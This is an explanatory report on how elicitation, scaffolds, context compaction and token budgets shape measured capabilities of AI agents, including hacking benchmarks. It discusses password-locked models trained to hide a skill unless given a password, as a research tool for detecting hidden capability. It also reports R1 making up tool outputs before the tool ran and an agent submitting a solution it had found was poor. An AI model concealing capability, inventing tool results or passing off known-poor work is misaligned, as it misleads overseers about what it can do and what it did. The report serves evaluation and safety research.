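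The second model, R1, is stronger evidence that training was the problem. DeepSeek had trained it to reason at length before answering, and it beat V3 by 30 and 38 percentage points on two coding tests, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. But METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) puts R1's time horizon at just over 35 minutes and V3's at just under 33. METR was surprised, because OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview had improved much more over GPT-4o on the same tasks.

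R1's failures help explain the result. It sometimes called a tool and then made up the output before the tool had run. It occasionally sent no command, or several, when told to send exactly one at a time. When its code failed, it often kept trying to repair it, although METR thought starting again might have worked better. METR describes these failures as "possibly due to a lack of post-training enhancements" and suggests basic agentic training could help R1 a lot too. Less than a week of work on the scaffold had already noticeably improved R1's performance on METR's practice tasks.

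### Finding out why an agent failed

METR's early guidelines on elicitation describe how to keep failures like R1's from distorting a result. The evaluator first gives the model at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, then provides a command line, room to reason and some way of managing long tasks. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the one that scores highest. If the model is still worse than its predecessors at basics such as following a tool's format, the elicitation is incomplete.

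Next, the evaluator runs the agent on a development set, a group of practice tasks kept separate from the test, and sorts the failures into three kinds:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, or an agent that submits unchecked work with most of its budget left.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical idea.
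- A trade-off has a fix that helps on one task but may do harm on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but an agent told to check less may miss errors elsewhere.

The evaluator fixes all the spurious failures and seriously tries to fix the rest, through training or changes to the scaffold. It can stop once it has addressed every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important.

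The evaluator runs the test only after that. If a spurious failure still occurs, the evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The two sets of tasks need to be separate because adjusting the agent to the test tasks would raise its score without making it better at new ones.

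Finally, the evaluator looks for signs that something went wrong. Many failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set suggests that the agent is fitted too closely to that set. The evaluator also tries the whole procedure on a familiar model, and publishes a report stating that it knows of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Any safety margin for later improvements is added to the measured score.

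Deciding which failures are spurious is the hard part. METR suggests that an attentive non-expert should be able to spot and correct them, and that the same mistake should recur in the same direction. V3's loops fit this description well, and METR's guidelines list repetitive behaviour as an example. But METR tested V3 without the basic fine-tuning that its guidelines put first. METR also considered the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

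For a well-trained model, the correction may be modest. A commenter in *tdko's shortform*, an online forum thread, says GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, had a time horizon of 137 minutes and could have reached 161 without spurious failures. That is a gain of about 18%, though the figure is second-hand.

An evaluator has to examine transcripts to sort failures, but a large test produces more text than staff can read. UK AISI had 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words, from nine models that attempted each of 71 hacking exercises ten times. Staff read a sample of the failed attempts, then used software to count messages and tool calls across the whole set. To find particular behaviours, they searched for keywords and had another language model label messages from some runs.

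The worst problem was that one model did almost nothing but refuse in about 30% of its attempts. It usually entered its apology into the answer-submission tool, and it called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve the tasks it had never tried. If UK AISI had looked only at the pass rate, those attempts would all have counted as failures to hack.

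Other models behaved like chatbots waiting for a user. Three of them made a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold kept prompting them to continue. Some said the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave instructions to a user who wasn't there. Long messages like these tended to appear late in a run, when the model had largely stopped using its tools. Training on multi-step tasks might correct this habit, but more knowledge of hacking would not obviously help.

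The newest model from each of the two developers hardly ever gave up in this way, although one still refused some tasks. Each solved 55% of the exercises at least once, two to four times the share that models from early 2024 had solved. Better agentic habits probably account for some of the improvement, but the newer models may also know more about security, and transcripts cannot show how much each contributed. UK AISI acknowledges that its data do not show which problems a different prompt or scaffold would have fixed. Finding out whether training would fix a failure requires training the model and testing it again.

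### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden capability

If a model fails a task but succeeds after brief fine-tuning, it probably had most of the skill already. But an evaluator doesn't know how much skill an ordinary model has, so they can't tell whether the fine-tuning brought out all of it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models whose hidden skill they could measure.

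They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In one case, a coding model with 7 billion weights wrote programs as badly as a model with 1 billion unless it saw the password. They then tried to recover the skill by fine-tuning each model without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

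On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one recognisable type of problem also recovered performance on other types. Poor examples worked less well, even in larger numbers. When the researchers had no good examples but could tell good answers from bad, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the hidden performance, as long as the model's first attempts were not too weak.

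In later experiments with models under a tougher kind of lock, prompts could still recover hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons, but only further training restored their performance on programming tasks. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the models could not program.

The number of training examples helps to distinguish revealing a skill from teaching it. One program cannot teach a model to program, so a large jump in performance after one example means the model already had the skill. After a long run of reinforcement learning, the model may have learned something new. There is no sharp line between revealing and teaching, and Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is often unclear with ordinary models whether fine-tuning has uncovered a skill or taught it again.

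Their results may also make recovering a capability look easier than it would be for an agent. The models were small and gave single answers, without tools or long sequences of actions. A password-locked model has already learned the good behaviour, whereas V3 may never have learned to recover from a failed command, so one example would probably not make it a good agent.

For a safety decision, whether training reveals a capability or teaches it matters less if an attacker has the resources to do either. In worst-case fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the model for the dangerous task to see how capable an attacker could make it, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. This test is most valuable before a developer releases a model's weights, because the developer can't recall them afterwards.

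### Models kept from cyber training

Two models from 2026 show how hard it is to interpret a score when a developer has limited a model's training in a dangerous skill. Anthropic did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July, on cybersecurity tasks, and thinks its considerable hacking skills came from general improvement. The table compares it with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, the company's strongest cyber model at the time. In OSS-Fuzz, the agent looks for flaws in open-source software and tries to exploit them. In Firefox 147, it starts from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic turned off its safeguards for these tests.

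| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any progress | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, attempts with any progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at the early stages but much worse at finishing an exploit. Lack of practice could explain this, but Mythos 5 is a different model and may be stronger for other reasons.

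Anthropic's ExploitBench results suggest that giving up too soon accounts for little of Opus 5's difficulty. In one set of runs, the scaffold told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, which raised its average only from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 capability flags. But on UK AISI's cyber ranges, an earlier version of Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, completing an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones in eight out of ten attempts. Those ranges contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so an agent may need persistence and general technical skill more than specialised skill in writing exploits.

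The cyber chapter of Anthropic's card reports no attempt to fine-tune Opus 5 to close its gap with Mythos 5. The scores are good evidence of what Opus 5 can do as customers receive it, but they don't show how quickly someone with the weights could improve it. Anthropic keeps the weights private, so only Anthropic or someone who stole them could do this.

The same question applies to Moonshot's Kimi models, whose weights anyone can download. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Refusals do not seem to explain the difference, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

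The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may be the reason. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, Fable's restrictions on hacking could have left K3 with few examples of it. But this explanation is conjecture and depends on an accusation, and other gaps in training could explain a low score just as well.

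K3's score was a poor guide to what further training could achieve. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same base as K3 but received much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). K3 solved 33.3% of Moonshot's in-house exploit tasks, while a version of K3.1 Pro trained without removing any cyber data solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). K3 was already a fairly reliable agent by Irregular's account, so METR's finding that competent training leaves little to gain seems to apply to better prompts and scaffolds, but not to more training by the developer.

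Moonshot did not release the version that scored 90.5%. It had noticed that hacking ability rose steadily during post-training, and it traced the rise to security material in the data for mid-training, the stage before post-training, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the company did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of cyber capability. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages, kept the general coding tasks, and measured the effect.

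The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with normal protections switched on. The agent got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks. Removing the data doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. General training in coding and agentic work seems to have been enough to produce most of the remaining improvement.

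It is unclear whether brief training would restore the missing 9.5 points. The released model already has the general skills and may need only a little practice applying them to exploits. But Moonshot removed the material during training rather than training the model to hide what it knew, so some of the knowledge may be missing. The results with password-locked models don't settle this, because those models certainly had the skill.

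A direct test would be to fine-tune the released model on a few solved exploits for flaws outside the benchmark, rerun the benchmark, and repeat with larger sets. If a few dozen examples brought the score to 90%, the released model already had the capability. If it took thousands of examples or a long run of reinforcement learning, the model lacked the capability, although a well-funded attacker could still restore it. Without such a test, the 90.5% is a better guide than the 81% to what a determined attacker could get from the weights, and training specifically on exploits might raise the score further.

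## How the scaffold changes the result

An evaluator can turn a failing agent into a successful one without retraining the model, just by changing the software around it. In some of the clearest cases, the only change was how much of its own earlier work the model had access to.

### The parts of a scaffold

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven scaffolds for coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code, and the largest are thousands of times longer. Nearly all contain some version of the same parts, several of which guard against a particular kind of failure.

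The control loop keeps the agent running until it meets a stopping condition. Without a loop, the model would give one answer and stop. A poor stopping condition can have a similar effect. If the loop ends whenever the model writes a message without a command, an agent that pauses to explain how it will fix the login code will have its run ended before it changes any of that code.

An agent's tools determine what it can do and how easily it makes mistakes. Mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line, while Claude Code has 43 tools. A command line is enough for most programming, but an agent that uses typed commands to edit a long file can damage it with one misplaced quotation mark. A dedicated editing tool can reject an edit if the text to be replaced doesn't match the file.

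The scaffold's memory determines what the model sees once its history outgrows the context window. Mini-SWE-agent lets the history grow. Other scaffolds drop the oldest messages, use compaction or let the agent keep notes. An agent with poor memory tends to repeat fixes that have already failed.

Retries protect a run from faults unrelated to the model. If the connection times out three hours into a task, a scaffold that doesn't resend the request may record a failure. OpenAI notes that saving the state of the work and retrying failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler scaffold.

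Subagents have their own context windows. In Claude Code, the main agent can send a subagent to search a large codebase and receive only the answer, so the search results don't fill the main agent's window. Subagents can also prevent mistakes. In Triframe, a scaffold that METR (2026) uses for many of its tests, an advisor suggests a strategy before every action, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare them. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action.

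Some parts of a scaffold contribute more than others. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which software redesigned a scaffold that started with only a command line. With the redesigned scaffold, the model scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The improvement came from tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools), not from changes to the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions.

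### A long task that outgrows the context window

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games made by ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of general intelligence. The agent gets no instructions and must discover by experiment what its moves do and how to win. Its score depends on how efficiently it solves each level compared with human players. GPT-5.6 Sol had already completed the video game Pokémon FireRed, but its official score on these much smaller games was 7.8%.

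ARC Prize's scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. Suppose the model pressed a switch, saw a wall move, and worked out that it must press the switch again before crossing the room. On the next turn, it could see that it had pressed the switch, along with a brief note, but not its plan, so it had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began dropping the oldest messages, so the model could lose the only evidence of what the switch did.

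OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a second set of runs with two changes. The scaffold kept the reasoning from one action to the next, and it summarized old messages (compaction) instead of dropping them. In the example, the agent would now keep its plan between actions, and when the context window filled, the summary could include the fact that the switch moves the wall.

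With the two changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol also wrote about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move.

The 25-point gain combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much compaction alone contributed. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set a record of 30.2% in the official scaffold. But the changes seem fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can turn on. He rules out scaffolds that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, which could do part of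 the agent's work.

Compaction can also lose information. OpenAI acknowledges that a summary may leave out why an earlier fix failed, which an agent needs to know to avoid trying it again. Codex now has an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across context windows and search the earlier windows for anything the notes missed.

### Compaction in hacking tests

Hacking fills a context window quickly because the agent tries many approaches and its tools print long logs. GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on OpenAI's cyber ranges, a set of 15 attack scenarios that test this kind of work.

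The headline score in the GPT-5.5 system card would largely hide such an effect. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted it as passed if any run succeeded, and GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios. Under this rule, an agent that succeeds on 20% of its runs has a 97% chance of passing a scenario. A scaffold that doubled its success rate would raise that chance by less than 3 percentage points, although an attacker would notice the difference.

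GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to work across several context windows, and OpenAI let it use up to ten in its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5 failed all four of the cyber range scenarios that have results for both models, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed them all.

Irregular, the outside security company, found the new model's hacking ability similar to GPT-5's or slightly lower. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. Irregular had access to scaffolding for compaction but not enough time to experiment with it. Its tasks also differed from OpenAI's, so compaction may not explain all of the difference between the two companies' results. Irregular concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help, but it had not made full use of compaction,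 which OpenAI considered a main cause of the model's improvement. OpenAI's safety advisers recommended that the company keep checking that outside testers were drawing out enough of its models' ability.

METR tested the same model with compaction and did not find that the model performed significantly better than in METR's usual scaffold. This may be because METR's tasks filled the context window less often.

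Irregular turned on automatic compaction for the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex. According to OpenAI, the model averaged about 80% on medium and hard challenges in two of Irregular's three categories. It still solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, the set of longer operations, so a full context window was not the only obstacle there.

### Comparisons across many models

All the results so far concern OpenAI's models and mostly one part of the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three whole scaffolds across five models from three developers. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require searching the web, reading files and combining the information. Starace registered the predictions in advance, used 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, and planned three attempts at each question for every pairing of model and scaffold.

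One scaffold was ReAct, a plain control loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. In the third, the model had to write a complete plan before using any tools, then carried it out.

Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest gap between scaffolds. On the harder questions, it answered 56% correctly in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's score on the same questions differed by only 6 points between its best and worst scaffolds.

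Opus's 28-point gap probably overstates the benefit of dividing up the work. A software fault ended many of its runs in the two more structured scaffolds, and the 28-point figure excludes those runs. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The fault occurred when fetching a web page returned an error, so the missing runs may also have involved harder questions than average. ReAct also had different tools: it had a web browser, while the structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained about the same amount from both structured scaffolds, so the tools they shared may explain much of the gain over ReAct.

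The results for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model in the study, are cleaner evidence that the scaffold's structure matters. On the easier questions, it scored 22.6% when it had to write a full plan first, and clearly better with the planner, actor and rater, which had the same tools.

The transcripts suggest that structure might help agents recover from failed tool calls. On the harder questions, agents in ReAct made 22 tool calls on average, compared with 9 and 6 in the other two scaffolds. When a tool call went wrong, the ReAct agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time, against 57% with a rater and 51% with a written plan. A rater may notice the error, or a written plan may still be usable after it, but Starace did not test either explanation. The models also ran with extended reasoning turned off. Developers normally leave it on for their most important tests, so the gaps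 might be different in a system card.

Starace cites an older result that shows a similarly large difference. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the model's ability to fix software by almost half.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for the same effect in existing data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes the accuracy and cost of 18 models on eight agentic benchmarks. Most models ran in both a general scaffold, where the agent takes every action by writing Python code, and a scaffold designed for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers compare this saving with about two years of ordinary progress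 in making models cheaper to run.

The price of a run and the choice of benchmark accounted for about half the variation in scores. Which scaffold was used explained more of the remaining variation than which model was used.

That finding depends on how different the models and scaffolds in the sample are, so it doesn't show that scaffolds generally matter more than models. Including a few much weaker models would have given the model a larger share. The general scaffold is also an unusual baseline, and the specialised ones may be fitted too closely to their benchmarks.

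The same scaffold can help one model and hurt another. On GAIA, switching to the specialised scaffold made some models cheaper to run and more accurate, but made others worse. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, the specialised scaffold helped every model. When the effects are mixed, switching scaffolds changes the models' ranking, so an evaluator can't correct for a poor scaffold by adding the same number of points to every score.

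### When a simple scaffold is enough

Companies have put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex, and some readers of METR's time horizons suspected that METR's plainer scaffolds were limiting the models' performance. METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its usual tasks and comparing the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

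METR used bootstrapping, recalculating the time horizons on many random samples of its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two scaffolds were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may be better for this model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed the preliminary estimate for Claude Code.

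The transcripts show some problems with using a product built for people in an automated test. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more, such as saving its changes, though there was no user to accept. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found that its solution was poor only after finishing a four-step plan, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited how often the agent could query a function, it used up most of the queries with a script that didn't print the answers.

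METR acknowledges that its versions of the two products were rough, and that stronger instructions not to give up might have improved the results moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a variant that might be much better at using Codex. METR doubts that the variant would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be large, so this part of the comparison doesn't rule out serious under-elicitation.

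Mini-SWE-agent is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Barbaste and colleagues note that its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The scores come from the systems' makers, who used different models at different times, so they show only that a very small scaffold can be good enough for this kind of task.

These findings are consistent with the large gaps elsewhere if scaffolds lower scores mostly by leaving out something the model needs. ARC Prize's scaffold deleted reasoning that Sol needed on the next move. METR's scaffolds are simple, but they seem to have given Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 what those models needed for METR's tasks. Once a scaffold does that, extra prompts, planning steps and subagents appear to add much less. In METR's earlier experiment with GPT-4, better prompts and tools also added little to an agent that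 already worked.

### Why a model may do best in the scaffold it trained with

What counts as essential depends partly on the model's training. Reinforcement learning strengthens habits that work in the training scaffold. If an editing tool requires changes in a particular format, the model learns that format. If its reasoning stays in view between actions, the model has little need to write its plans elsewhere. These habits cause failures in a scaffold that rejects the familiar format or deletes the reasoning.

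This is probably why the original ARC-AGI-3 scaffold lowered Sol's score so much. OpenAI trains its models to keep private reasoning in the conversation and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long. ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. The two settings therefore restored the conditions Sol was trained under.

Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research. They speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting the scaffold to suit the model, something outside developers would struggle to match. Their data can't confirm this, and METR's result with Opus 4.5 suggests that any such advantage doesn't extend to every kind of task.

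A scaffold from a company other than the model's developer may also raise a model's score far above the official result. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in its software, compared with the official 30.16%. The company was testing its own product, so its figure deserves less weight than a result from ARC Prize.

### ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra

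After the dispute over Sol, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. Its Standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model must decide what to write in visible notes for later. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own machinery for managing context. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort, with costs rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

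| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

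The best scores in the two scaffolds differ by 37 points, and at low effort the gap is about 80 points. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. Effort mattered a great deal in the Standard scaffold but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard scaffold with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning thinks more in its visible notes, which the scaffold keeps.

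OpenAI's launch page listed Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about the different scaffold. In ARC Prize's own scaffolds, the official score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, and most of that improvement presumably came from the new model. The rise from 62.7% to 99.9% came from the scaffold. The title of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is therefore only half right. With OpenAI's settings on both models, Astra still scores far above Sol's 38.3%, although Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's from a set that ARC Prize does not fully publish.

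ARC Prize now reports both results, each labeled with its conditions. It keeps the Standard scaffold to compare developers consistently, and because it believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games in that scaffold. The Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with features available to its customers. Chollet had conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but he considered this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and costs.

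The Provider Adapter uses the developer's machinery to carry private reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize can't read that reasoning, though anyone with the records can read the notes in the Standard scaffold. An outside evaluator who uses the Provider Adapter to get Astra's best score therefore sees less of how the agent reached it.

### Whether the effect shrinks as models improve

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On GAIA's easier questions, the Anthropic models' results fit this prediction. With the faulty runs excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the most capable model, was the most sensitive to the scaffold. The different tools in ReAct complicate these figures too, but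 nothing in them suggests that the scaffold stops mattering on difficult work. A strong model can answer an easy question in almost any scaffold, but a harder task takes more steps, which give the model more chances to lose something important.

A better model can partly make up for a scaffold's weakness. In the Standard scaffold, Astra wrote its notes in a dense shorthand of its own, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and the exact order of its next moves. These notes preserved much of what the scaffold would otherwise have lost, but Astra still scored 37 points lower than it did with its reasoning intact.

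Astra also built some of its own tools when ARC Prize tested it in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which provides a sandbox for running programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, then checked the predictions against what happened. A model that can do this depends less on an evaluator to supply the right tools, as long as the scaffold lets it write and run programs.

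The scaffold's memory management may be harder for a model to replace, because an agent can't write down reasoning that the scaffold has deleted. Evaluators also set longer tasks as models improve, which makes a full context window or a dropped connection more likely. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to matter at least as much in future as they do now, but the leaderboard has too few results over time to test this.

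## How token budgets and repeated attempts change the result

When an agent runs out of tokens, the evaluator records a failure, just as if the agent did not know how to do the task. METR found that quadrupling the token budget made almost no difference to Claude Code's performance on METR's tasks. The effect can be much larger on long hacking exercises. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on a cyber range by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

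### Capability as a curve

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent N times with a large budget and notes how many tokens it had used whenever it succeeded. The success rate at any smaller budget B is then

S(B) = (number of runs that succeeded within B tokens) / N

If an agent makes ten runs, each limited to 50 million tokens, and four succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens, its score is 10% with a budget of 2 million, 20% with 10 million and 40% with 50 million. One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every budget up to the limit, as long as the agent doesn't adjust its pace to the budget. An evaluator who has already paid for the long runs can publish all these scores at almost no extra cost.

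If the score is still rising at the token limit, the final score is only a lower bound on what the same agent could do with more tokens. A score that has leveled off is better evidence that the agent has reached the limit of its ability, but something else in the test, such as a cap on turns, may have stopped the score from rising.

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most to a safety decision. UK AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million for each hour of human work. At that rate, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would stop an agent on any task that takes a human longer than about an hour and 40 minutes, but would be ten times what the agent needed for a ten-minute task.

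### UK AISI's studies in 2026

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes a joint experiment with Irregular. Each organisation tested models released before November 2025 and models released that month on some of its private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's control loop and used something similar to compaction.

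Both generations of model did better with larger budgets, but the newer models gained more. In UK AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI concluded that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that evaluators usually allow for hacking tasks. It also acknowledged that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

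McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work beyond hacking. They tested Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 in a single ReAct scaffold with compaction. The five benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro, which test coding; FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields; and HealthBench Hard, which grades answers in medical conversations against rubrics written by doctors.

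Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five, the scaffold told the model whether each submitted answer was right. In the other five, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, except on HealthBench, where the best answer's partial score counted.

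The table shows the average gain when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from the top of the range other evaluators typically use. The last column converts each gain to a gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the increases varied widely in size.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
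| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising token budgets beyond typical levels would improve scores little on the two coding tests. That conclusion fits SWE-bench Pro better than Terminal-Bench, where the gain was small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, almost as fast as on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, however, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

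The gains also depend on where the measurement starts. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the same research, reports that performance improved by about 25% on the coding tests when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam when it rose from 1 million to 5 million. UK AISI does not specify whether these are percentage points. Many published results on the coding tests come from runs nearer to 1 million tokens than to 10 million, because Terminal-Bench gives half its tasks 15 minutes or less and some evaluators stop SWE-bench Pro after 50 turns. These results could be missing most of the gain.

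On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. The models had no tools and nothing to test as they answered the medical questions, so more tokens gave them no new information. UK AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A low HealthBench score on a modest budget is therefore better evidence of a limit in capability than a low hacking score. However, McFadyen and colleagues warn that their scaffold or the grading model may have lowered the HealthBench scores.

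Humanity's Last Exam fits this explanation less well. The models had no tools there either, but the larger budget still raised their scores by 8 points without feedback and 15 points with it. It helps to be told that an answer is wrong. Exam candidates don't normally get that feedback, but hackers do, because they can see whether an exploit worked.

McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed UK AISI's results from ten models on 71 hacking tasks and from five models on The Last Ones. On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early because it could not complete any more steps, and Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of them.

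Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Their token efficiency improved less consistently. A small fixed budget therefore tends to understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, which makes progress look slower than it is. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

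### How many tokens an hour of human work requires

UK AISI compared the length of a task for a skilled human with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The data covered 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. They roughly followed a power law:

tokens needed = a × (human time)^b

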